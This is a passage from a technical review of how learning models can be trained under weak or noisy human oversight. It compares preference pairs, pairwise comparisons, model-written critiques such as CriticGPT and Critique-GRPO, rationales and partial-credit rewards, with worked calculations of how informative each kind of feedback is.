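It is also unclear what the models learn from such pairs. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8B reasoning model on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems, all written by one 4B model. Their four datasets covered every combination of correct and incorrect answers as the preferred and rejected solutions. The model started at about 71.1% on mathematics tests and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% with each dataset. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones also raised its score.

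Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Their results support this to some extent, since training on 5,000 pairs selected for large differences in how well one step followed from another worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. But the model would also improve under reversed labels if preference training helped it regardless of the labels, as coin-toss rewards helped Qwen. Comparison studies therefore need a control with coin-toss labels too.

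The most serious challenge to the size rule comes from Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models also predicts the label. Suppose that a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_c of chosen responses and p_r of rejected ones. Curci and colleagues show that someone who saw only this feature could identify the chosen response with accuracy

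1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If 70% of the larger model's responses and 30% of the smaller one's contain bullet points, then 70% of the responses with bullet points come from the larger model. This share doesn't fall as the dataset grows, and it can be higher within a single subject, such as mathematics, where the models' formatting may differ most. A student can therefore satisfy the training objective by copying formatting.

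In one set of experiments, preference data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, raised a 1B student model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Other student models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with data from single pairs than with data from many models. Using more models to write the responses made up part of the difference in most cases, even without a judge.

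This is hard to reconcile with Tülu's improvement, which also came from a single pair. Geng and colleagues repeated that result on a 7B OLMo model, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its developers' preference data. The two groups used different students, prompts and response writers. Curci and colleagues also report that the developers of Olmo 3 found the size rule and judge-based data complementary. The rule evidently works only in some settings, and neither group has identified why.

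### What comparisons cannot locate

*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows how far comparisons can replace labels on individual cases for separating acceptable cases from unacceptable ones.

The method first sorts the cases from worst to best using pairwise comparisons. It then divides the sorted list into groups and uses binary search to find where "unacceptable" turns into "acceptable". Each step collects verdicts on some cases in the middle group, and the majority verdict determines whether the search continues in the upper or lower half. With 1,024 cases in 64 groups, sorting takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons, and finding the boundary then takes about six majority votes.

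A learner without comparisons needs more verdicts as the candidate rules become more complex, but one with comparisons needs only as many as it would take to find one cut-off on a line. Someone still has to supply the comparisons, but they are often easier to obtain than verdicts. Xu and colleagues give the example of materials scientists who can't predict a material's properties accurately but can quickly tell which of two sets of conditions is more promising.

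Comparisons alone don't determine the cut-off. If g(x) is the quality of output x, then g(x) and g(x) + t produce the same comparisons for any constant t. A ranking of ten bridge designs is the same whether all ten are safe or all ten would collapse. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can succeed with fewer verdicts than finding one cut-off requires. If an overseer's verdicts are only 52% accurate, a majority vote needs about 2,500 of them before the expected margin is twice the typical fluctuation. Six such votes need 15,000 verdicts. That is far fewer than learning the whole rule from verdicts would take, but it is still a lot of work.

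The sorting must also be very accurate. Let ν be the share of all pairs in which the overseer ranks an unacceptable output above an acceptable one. If verdicts are used only to set the cut-off, the final classifier is wrong on a share √ν of outputs in the worst case. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% therefore requires ν to be 1% or less. An overseer who is right on 76% of mixed pairs from a balanced set has ν = 0.12, because half of all pairs are mixed, and the worst-case error is about 35%. The worst case assumes that the mistakes follow a consistent but wrong ranking. Random mistakes are less harmful because repeated comparisons average them out.

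Even perfect comparisons can be redundant. In *Active Learning with Label Comparisons*, Yona, Moran and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which each input has one best label out of k, and an annotator can say which of two labels fits it better. With ten labels, there are 45 such comparisons per input. Together they give the complete order of the labels, which carries up to 21.8 bits, while naming the best label gives at most 3.3. Yet for linear classifiers on a one-dimensional input, Yona and colleagues prove that a learner given all 45 comparisons for each randomly drawn input may need as many inputs as one given only the best label. The learner has to locate the boundaries where the best label changes, and it can do this from the best labels of inputs near each boundary.

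Comparisons do help when the learner can choose which ones to request. Finding an input's best label among k labels by knockout takes k − 1 comparisons. Yona and colleagues use fewer by asking only about labels whose regions share a boundary. When the inputs lie on a line, each label has at most two such neighbours, so most of the other comparisons are unnecessary.

### Comparisons against demonstrations

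In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people choose well. In their simulated grid worlds, a robot had to infer how much a person valued squares of each colour. Demonstrations, in which the person picks one behaviour out of all possible ones, were the most informative type of feedback at high β. At low β, comparisons were more informative, even though the simulated person was equally reliable when giving either type of feedback.

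For example, suppose a robot can do 100 things, four of which are trips to different places. The person wants one of those trips, which is worth 1 to them, and everything else is worth 0. With β = 10, a demonstration almost always shows the right trip and gives 1.99 bits, while a comparison between two of the trips gives 0.5 bits, because half the time the person wants neither. With β = 0.1, the person chooses almost at random, and 96% of demonstrations show something pointless. A demonstration then gives about 0.00006 bits, while the comparison gives 0.0009 bits, about 16 times as much, because whoever set the question left out the 96 pointless options.

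When people answer at close to chance, a comparison can be a much better question if someone knows which two options to offer, but its value is still tiny in absolute terms. The finding also qualifies the advice of Jeon and colleagues, who found demonstrations best early on, because the best order depends on how reliable the person is.

Ghosal and colleagues report that overestimating β harms learning more than underestimating it. A learner that assumes too high a β treats each mistake as strong evidence, because the probability it assigns to a mistaken choice under the true goal shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. A learner that assumes too low a β only stays uncertain for longer. Estimating β from tasks with a known goal improved learning even when the simulated person was short-sighted instead of random, but not when the person was over-optimistic about outcomes.

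They also tested seven people, whose demonstrations were made worse by deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β to each type of feedback helped, especially when the robot could choose which type to request. But the participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the study provides little evidence about people whose comparisons are close to guesses.

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove that, when the teacher never makes mistakes, unlimited comparisons rule out more wrong goals than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. A comparison can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration or correction only ranks behaviours that start from the same situation, and an emergency stop only ranks a run against the same run cut short.

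With five queries, the order changed and demonstrations narrowed down the goal most, because each one implies that the chosen behaviour is at least as good as every alternative. Comparisons also did poorly when Larian and colleagues drew the pairs at random. In a world with lava to avoid, two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it, and emergency stops were more useful. All these results assume perfect choices. Only the point about uninformative pairs carries over to near-chance overseers, because it applies whatever the overseer's accuracy.

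### Weak supervisors of reward models

Burns and colleagues have already tested comparisons at scale in weak-to-strong training, and the results were poor. In reward modelling, they usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, much less than on tasks with verdict-like labels. If comparisons generally solved the problem of weak supervision, reward modelling should have produced some of the best results.

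Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a second difficulty in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained 8B reward models (the students) on the preferences of supervisor models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each student on the dataset it was trained on and the other two of the same type. With ordinary training, students beat their supervisors on the dataset they were trained on in 9 of 12 cases, by up to 4.9 percentage points, and fell below them in the other three, by up to 3.1 points.

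On the other datasets, students usually still did better than their supervisors but scored far below strong models trained on true labels. The average shortfall was 1.01 points on a student's own dataset and 6.37 points elsewhere. Weak supervision accounts for only about 1.15 of the 6.37 points. The rest remained when the student trained on the original preference labels, so most of the problem is that the datasets differ in what counts as a better answer. Le and colleagues reduced the shortfall to 5.45 points by keeping the student's internal representations close to their state before training.

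Their figures also show that there is often little room to measure weak-to-strong generalization on preferences. For one pair of Qwen models, a gain of 0.45 points produced a PGR of 173%, because the supervisor was only about a quarter of a point below the ceiling. In another case the PGR exceeded 1,500%. Le and colleagues warn that the measure becomes erratic when the gap is small, and they rely more on plain differences in accuracy.

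Neither study tests near-chance comparisons by people, since small models supplied the weak labels. But both rule out the idea that the pairwise format is enough by itself.

### Does comparing make bias worse?

Comparison removes errors that both outputs share, but an error that favours only one of them remains. Suppose the worse output has an irrelevant attraction, such as a more confident tone, that adds b to its apparent value. The overseer then picks the better output with probability

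1/(1 + exp(−β(Δ − b)))

With β = 1 and a quality gap of 2, a bias of b = 0.5 lowers accuracy from 88% to 82%. With a gap of 0.2, it lowers accuracy from 55% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. Close pairs are therefore the least informative and the most affected by bias, and collecting more labels on them would teach the learner to prefer a confident tone.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) compares pairwise preferences with absolute scores, using language models as judges. When a response included distracting features that the judge favored, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, while absolute scores flipped in only 9%. The paper concludes that absolute scores reflected quality better. This may be because superficial differences stand out more when two answers are side by side.

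The higher agreement among human experts would suggest the opposite, but the two findings are compatible. Comparison helps people who lack a common standard for "good", because they no longer need one. It doesn't help a judge who consistently prefers the wrong feature, and such a judge may even look more reliable because their answers are consistent. The results for AI judges may not hold for people. The 9% may also be partly due to coarse scores, because on a short scale a small advantage, deserved or not, often doesn't change the score.

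## Critiques, corrections and rationales

A comparison shows which of two outputs is better, but not where the worse one goes wrong. In the bus example, "the first mistake is in the last step" also implies that the first two steps are right. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much such statements help an idealised learner.

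### A theory of feedback in words

In their model, a learner makes a series of attempts at a task. Each attempt earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only a comment on the attempt. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the task fully enough to determine the reward for any attempt. One of them is true, and the comments help rule out the others.

To use the comments, the learner needs a verifier, a procedure that takes an attempt, a comment and a hypothesis and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the comment. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads and hears that the bet matched. A match is impossible if the probability is 0, so that hypothesis gets a loss of 1 and the other two get 0. These losses don't measure whether heads was a good bet. If the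 comment had been that the bet missed and the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier could have given the fair-coin hypothesis a loss above 0.

Xu and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of attempts in which the reward of each attempt is still uncertain given the comments on the earlier ones, meaning that two hypotheses fit all those comments but predict clearly different rewards for that attempt. If the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to determine the reward of every other attempt. It is infinite if the comments are random text.

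The main example is a hidden solution with L steps and k possible choices at each step. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if every step is right. With ten choices at each of five steps, there are 100,000 possible solutions.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of difficulty | With k = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | k^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first error | kL | 50 |
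| Position and correction of the first error | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

A learner told the position of the first error can keep everything before it and try another choice there. With nine wrong choices at each of five positions, it makes at most 45 wrong attempts. If each comment also corrects the error, it makes at most five. A learner that gets only "right" or "wrong" may need 99,999 wrong attempts.

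The right-or-wrong signal in this example is perfectly accurate, but it provides little information because nearly every attempt is wrong. On a random first attempt, it carries about 0.00018 bits, while the position of the first error carries about 0.52 bits, nearly 3,000 times as much. A one-bit label can therefore be almost useless even without noise.

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis whose average loss is close to the lowest. If one attempt is best under all of these hypotheses, HELiX makes that attempt. Otherwise, it makes the attempt with the highest reward predicted by any of them. The guaranteed limit on lost reward grows with the square root of the dimension, so reducing the dimension from 100,000 to 50 lowers that part of the limit by a factor of about 45. A task can have infinite dimension and still be trivial, for example when every comment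 names the best attempt but reveals nothing about the rewards of the others.

### Which assumptions survive near chance

The guarantee assumes that the learner can work out the reward of any attempt under any hypothesis, that it has a verifier that can interpret the comments, and that the comments are unbiased. Individual comments may be wrong, as long as no hypothesis has a lower average loss than the true one.

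The first two concern the learner, so a poor overseer doesn't make them false, but they may be false for other reasons. Xu and colleagues warn that language models may fail to score attempts fairly or to propose hypotheses that fit what has happened so far.

The third depends on how the overseer errs. Suppose the first error is in step 1 of five, and the overseer names step 1 in 30% of comments and each other step in 17.5%. A verifier that checks only whether the named step matches the hypothesis will favour the truth on average. But for this kind of feedback, Xu and colleagues' proof uses a verifier that penalises the squared distance between the named step and the hypothesised one. The named steps average 2.75, so the overseer's random mistakes would lead that verifier to favour a hypothesis that puts the error in step 3.

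With the matching verifier, the learner can overcome random mistakes by collecting more comments. It needs about 120 independent comments on the same attempt for the right step's lead to be twice the typical fluctuation. If the overseer names the right step 21% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, the learner needs about 10,000. As with verdicts, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the overseer's advantage over guessing. The critique still reduces the number of attempts that need judging, since 50 attempts with 10,000 comments each require 500,000 comments, while 100,000 attempts would require a billion.

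An overseer exactly at chance satisfies the third assumption trivially, because all positions tie, but the learner learns nothing from the feedback. An overseer who usually blames the step with the least familiar notation can violate the assumption. If that step gets more blame than the real error, the learner discards the true hypothesis. Xu and colleagues allow for a small violation of size Δ, which adds a loss of order √Δ per attempt. With Δ = 0.01, the added loss is on the order of a tenth of the maximum reward on every attempt, and more feedback of the same kind doesn't remove it.

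### Checking one claim instead of a whole output

An overseer who can't judge an output may still be able to judge a specific claim about it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with artificial tasks. In one, a model must alphabetize a list of words, and a critique names two adjacent words that are in the wrong order. Checking the critique means comparing two words, however long the list is. In another, the model must satisfy many logical clauses at once by setting each variable to true or false, and the critique names one clause that fails.

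Pointing out a fault helps an overseer see that an answer is wrong, but critiques don't offer the same help in confirming that an answer is right. One misplaced pair proves that a list is in the wrong order, while confirming that the order is right requires checking every pair. If a critic finds no faults, that is evidence that the answer is right only to the extent that the critic usually finds faults where they exist.

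A small calculation shows what the overseer has to contribute. Suppose half the outputs are bad, and a critic makes exactly one claim of error about every output. Let r be the share of bad outputs for which the claim is true. The overseer accepts true claims with probability t and false ones with probability f, and calls an output bad whenever they accept the claim. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + r(t − f)/2

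If r = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, accuracy is 74%, even if the overseer would be right only 50% of the time without the critique. If the overseer can barely tell true claims from false ones, with t = 0.55 and f = 0.45, accuracy falls to 53%. When t = f, even a perfect critic does not help. The critique replaces a hard judgement with an easier one, so its benefit depends on how much easier the new judgement is.

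In the validation task for *Tampered ML* (2026), the same person makes both judgements. They first see two designs for a machine learning experiment, one with a planted flaw such as data leakage, and choose the sounder one. After the flaw is revealed, they judge whether it is real and serious.

Some claims stay hard to check. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case where more than 80 AI agents all endorsed a false claim of a security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to attack the claim. The paper recommends empirical tests as part of the remedy, and a single test settled what it calls its most instructive failure. Running the code may be the only easy way to check a claim that reads convincingly. Other faults can't be stated in a short claim because they are spread over many parts of a program.

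People and models may also detect that something is wrong without being able to say what. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to critique the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques. If human overseers are similar, asking them for a critique instead of a verdict could lose information.

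### Model-written critiques for human reviewers

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of model-written critiques as an aid to labellers, using summaries of one aspect of a long text. Labellers had to find as many faults in each summary as they could. Half of the labellers saw eight critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the hidden flaw beforehand.

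Labellers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the aided ones, so a given critique was about as reliable with help as without. But labellers wrote more critiques with help. Valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

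Unaided labellers missed the planted flaw in nearly three out of four cases, but most of the faults they did report were real. They resemble the overseer who rarely says "bad" but is usually right when they do. The comparison is incomplete because every summary in this part of the study was misleading, so this part can't show how often labellers wrongly criticise good summaries.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied computer code rather than summaries. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to comment on such code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each of the same programs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues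 attributed the difference first to the reviewers' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They contributed mainly by removing comments. Their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone.

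In the same paper, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference overstates how much the critique helped any one reviewer, because CriticGPT had already selected suspicious answers. A persuasive critique could also have lowered ratings unfairly.

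More recent AI critics find more flaws. *PRISM* (2026) compares AI systems that review scientific papers with human reviews. The best system found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws that system reported were invalid, and for another system the share was at least 16.2%. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 medical prediction models, though a purpose-built script found all 24. The language model usually listed the planted flaw first among about four problems. Neither result shows whether a person could tell the real problems from the rest.

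### Help that people can use

The form of the help affects whether people can tell good advice from bad. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

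Jain and colleagues then tried ten forms of assistance on the difficult sentences. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on it too much. When they saw only search results and quoted evidence, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, or about 85% on the 280 sentences. But as people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more directive kinds of assistance did harm.

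This fits the formula for checking claims. Evidence can raise t without raising f because it gives people something to check, whereas a confident verdict can raise both. A persuasive but false explanation may also raise both, and Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias as a further obstacle.

Even when people recognise an error, their final answer may not reflect it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which would amount to 67% accuracy on a set with equal numbers of each. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases without one. If a developer used those revisions to identify errors, accuracy on the same balanced set would be 52%, close to chance. The experts'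 measured accuracy would therefore depend on which response the developer recorded.

### The price of false alarms

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also raises more false alarms. People behave similarly when a model makes it easier to produce claims. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), people who used a language model to look for software defects wrote more than twice as many tests as people who worked without one. Those with the model averaged 5.1 tests that raised false alarms, compared with 2.7 for those without. The paper attributes the extra false alarms mainly to the larger number of tests.

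Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI handled this trade-off in a code reviewer that succeeded CriticGPT. They want the reviewer to report a finding only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an unreported bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking a report takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A report is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. At 5%, the average report causes a net loss of 11.5 minutes. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the software project curl ended its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed bugs below 5%.

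OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That rate is a useful measure of practical value but an imperfect one of accuracy, since programmers may accept a wrong comment or ignore a right one.

Trębacz and colleagues are more willing to accept false alarms when critiques go to a training process instead of a person, because the false alarms then don't use up anyone's attention or trust. The same might apply to critiques from human overseers. Asking overseers to report only the faults they are sure of makes sense when a busy colleague will read the critiques, but a learner that can combine many critiques could also use tentative ones, provided that it can account for how often they are wrong.

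### Rationales as evidence about features

A rationale can help a learner by showing which parts of an output matter. Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko tested this in 2007 on film reviews. Annotators marked each review as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported their decision. For each highlight, the researchers made a copy of the review with that passage removed, and required the learner to be less sure about the copy than about the original. If f(x) is the learner's score for review x, x′ is the copy, and y is +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, the requirement is

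y × [f(x) − f(x′)] ≥ μ

where μ is a fixed margin. Training penalises violations but doesn't forbid them. If an annotator highlights "the plot drags" in a negative review, removing those words must make the review look less negative. The rationales significantly improved accuracy, and Zaidan and colleagues suggested that highlighting could sometimes be a better use of annotators' time than labelling more reviews.

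Highlights reduce the number of labels needed most when the learner would otherwise have to consider many more rules. In the bound for noisy labels given earlier, the number of labels grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. If exactly one of a million features determines the label and a rationale narrows the choice to a thousand, the learner needs only about 40% fewer labels. If a rule can instead use any combination of 10,000 features, and rationales narrow these to ten, it needs about 650 times fewer. In both cases, the number of labels still grows with the inverse square of the overseer's advantage over chance. The rationale also has to be right. An overseer who trusts any answer with many citations will highlight the citations, and the learner will pick up the wrong rule faster.

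Sanjoy Dasgupta and colleagues introduced a more interactive version in 2018, called discriminative feature feedback. The learner labels a new case and justifies the label by pointing to an earlier case that it treats as similar. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that distinguishes the two cases. For example, a learner might label an animal a horse because it resembles an earlier horse, and the teacher would reply that it is a zebra because it has stripes. The learner can then add an exception to its rule without searching through every feature.

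Dasgupta and Sivan Sabato extended the method to imperfect teachers in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020). They proved limits on the learner's mistakes that don't depend on the number of features. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) lowers those limits, but they still grow with the number of times the teacher departs from the rules of the exchange. The results therefore suit a knowledgeable teacher who occasionally slips. If a teacher named irrelevant features half the time, the guarantee would soon be too weak to be useful.

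Written reasons can enter preference training too. One approach adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = preference loss − γ log P(reason)

Here P(reason) is the probability the model assigns to the overseer's written reason, and γ sets its weight. The model has to predict why the overseer chose an answer as well as which answer they chose. This discourages it from relying on a superficial difference that happens to predict the choice but doesn't fit the reason. The added term doesn't help if the overseer chose on superficial grounds but gave a respectable reason.

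### Training on critiques: Critique-GRPO

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics problems with a method that uses critiques to produce new attempts. The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several answers to a question, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and subtracts the group's average. It then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

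Critique-GRPO gives the model the question, one of its failed answers and a critique, and the model tries again. The method scores these revised answers and adds some of them to the group of original answers, choosing correct ones first. If four original answers fail and one revision succeeds, the average reward is 0.2, so the revision gets +0.8 and each failure −0.2. The update gives extra weight to words in the revision to which the model had assigned low probability. The model learns to produce the revised answer from the question alone.

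The critique is not part of the loss. It only helps the model find a better answer, and a one-bit reward still determines what the model learns from that answer.

Good critiques can make a model much more likely to find the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after ordinary GRPO training and collected the 29% of training questions that it got wrong in all four attempts. When they told the model only that its answer was incorrect, 2.1% of its revisions were right. Also giving it the correct final answer did not help (2.0%). With a step-by-step critique from GPT-4o, 36.5% of revisions were right, although GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60% of the failed answers.

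The differences after training are smaller. The table gives the average score of the same Qwen model on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| GRPO with looser limits on each update | 42.7 |
| Critique-GRPO, told only "incorrect" | 44.6 |
| Critique-GRPO, also told the correct answer | 45.3 |
| Critique-GRPO, step-by-step critiques (about 680 tokens) | 47.1 |
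| Critique-GRPO, longer critiques (about 2,080 tokens) | 46.0 |

Critique-GRPO also uses looser limits, so 42.7 is the fairer baseline. The method gained 4.4 points over that baseline, nearly half of them with critiques that contained no more information than the reward. The model benefited from a second try and from the way the method weighted successful tries. Detailed critiques added another 2.5 points, but making them three times as long lowered the score slightly.

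Zhang and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Language feedback by itself raised the average by only 0.6 points, better selection of revisions by 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely words by 3.1. The 0.6-point gain came entirely from one mathematics competition, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 40% to 52.5%, a difference of five questions out of 40. The average on the other seven tests fell by 1.1 points. The steps interact, since there would be no revisions to select or weight without the second attempts, but the experiment is poor evidence that critiques are enough without the rest of the method.

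Qwen models can also improve on random rewards, so it is important to check the results on another model family. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO raised the average score from 22.5 to 24.8, and Critique-GRPO raised it to 29.9. Performance also fell when Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, so at least some of the benefit depends on what the critiques contain.

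The critic need not be a larger model. Critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write them led to a score of 48.0, slightly better than with GPT-4o's critiques. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.1 when it critiqued its own answers, 68.3 with GPT-4o's critiques, and 63.8 with GRPO alone.

### Whose knowledge the critiques contain

None of these critics is a proxy for a person who is close to guessing. GPT-4o could often solve the problems itself, and in the example critique that Zhang and colleagues print, it explains the correct approach and gives the right answer. They also tested weak-to-strong generalization by having a weaker model write the revisions. The stronger model scored 65.6, compared with 63.8 with GRPO. But the weaker model received the correct final answers, so its revisions drew on knowledge that a weak overseer wouldn't have.

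CriticGPT's training relied on privileged knowledge as well. Most of the contractors who rated its critiques had inserted the bug themselves, so they could easily see whether a critique had found it. Contractors agreed with one another less when they rated critiques of unaltered code. McAleese and colleagues also trained critics on those ratings alone, and in automated evaluations these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. This result is probably the most relevant one for weak overseers, because the raters had to judge critiques without knowing beforehand what bugs the code had.

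Overseers can plant errors even in work where nobody could find the errors unaided. Someone who inserts a bug by changing one line of a long program knows where at least one bug is, even if they don't understand the rest. But planted bugs differ from a model's own mistakes, as McAleese and colleagues acknowledge, and a critic may learn to find only the kind that people think of inserting.

In other tasks, people are more capable than the model. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators watch a video, read a model's description of it and write a critique, which a model then uses to produce the final description. The critique has to be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one. An annotator who can see that a car is red doesn't need the model's opinion, and the revised description immediately shows whether the critique was clear enough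 to use.

When an overseer's verdicts are near chance, the weak point of a method like Critique-GRPO is the reward. Suppose 36.5% of revisions are right, and the overseer decides which to keep with 51% accuracy. Then 37.4% of the kept revisions will be right, so the filter barely helps. A developer could drop the filter and train the model to prefer revised answers to the originals, as in the experiments on learning from two weak answers. This only requires the critiques to improve answers on average. A developer could test whether they do on a small set of problems with known solutions, by comparing revisions that follow the overseer's critiques with revisions that follow critiques of randomly chosen steps.

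## Partial credit, confidence and ruling answers out

An overseer's verdict can also be close to chance even when the judgements behind it are fairly accurate, because combining them into one verdict can lose much of their information. Suppose an answer has ten parts and the overseer judges each part correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The overseer passes the answer only if all ten parts seem right. Half the answers are entirely correct, and each of the others has one bad part.

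### Ten marks and one verdict

A correct answer passes if the overseer makes no mistakes:

0.8^10 = 0.107

A flawed answer passes if the overseer misses the bad part and accepts the nine good ones:

0.2 × 0.8^9 = 0.027

The overseer therefore passes 10.7% of correct answers and rejects 97.3% of flawed ones, so the accuracy of the verdict is

(0.107 + 0.973)/2 = 0.540

Requiring ten approvals has the same effect as a very strict threshold, and the overseer rejects 93% of all answers. By the formula for random noise, a learner needs about 150 times as many labels when they are 54% accurate as when they are all correct. At 80% accuracy, it needs only 2.8 times as many.

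A learner that receives the ten marks separately can combine them better. Correct answers get 2 "bad" marks on average, and flawed ones get 2.6. If an answer has k "bad" marks, the odds that it is flawed are 0.25 + 0.375k to 1, so the odds are even at two marks, and a flaw is more likely than not at three or more. Rejecting only answers with at least three "bad" marks is 59% accurate, a gain of just five percentage points.

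Separate marks are valuable mostly because they help locate the flaw. A part marked "bad" is actually bad 17% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a part marked "good". The overseer does the same work either way, but the ten marks together provide about 0.56 bits of information about whether the answer has a flaw and where, while the verdict provides 0.02 bits.

Separate marks also make it possible to benefit from several overseers. If three overseers mark every part and the majority decides each mark, the marks are 89.6% accurate and the all-parts verdict is 64.7% accurate. If the three vote on their overall verdicts instead, the final verdict is only 51.5% accurate, because a correct answer rarely gets a pass from two of them.

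All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the overseer fully understands 60% of answers and guesses on every part of the rest. Each mark is still right 80% of the time, but the verdict is now 80% accurate too, so separate marks add much less. Shared errors are more damaging. If all three overseers misjudge the same two parts of every answer, every answer fails and voting changes nothing. The marks on the other eight parts are all correct, but a learner without known answers can't identify those eight.

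### Rewarding the share that is right

In reinforcement learning, partial credit is useful mainly because it separates attempts that would otherwise all earn zero and teach GRPO nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends it as a remedy for this problem. In the hardest mathematics run it describes, 70% of training steps under a right-or-wrong reward gave the model no direction in which to improve.

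Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested this remedy on programming problems, where automatic tests score each program. They compared a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise with a reward equal to the share of tests passed. They trained three models, with 16 attempts per problem, and evaluated them on 403 new problems. For one model, they also tried RLOO, a close relative of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of new problems solved within one attempt and within 16.

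| Model and method | One attempt, all-or-nothing reward | One attempt, partial credit | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing reward | 16 attempts, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
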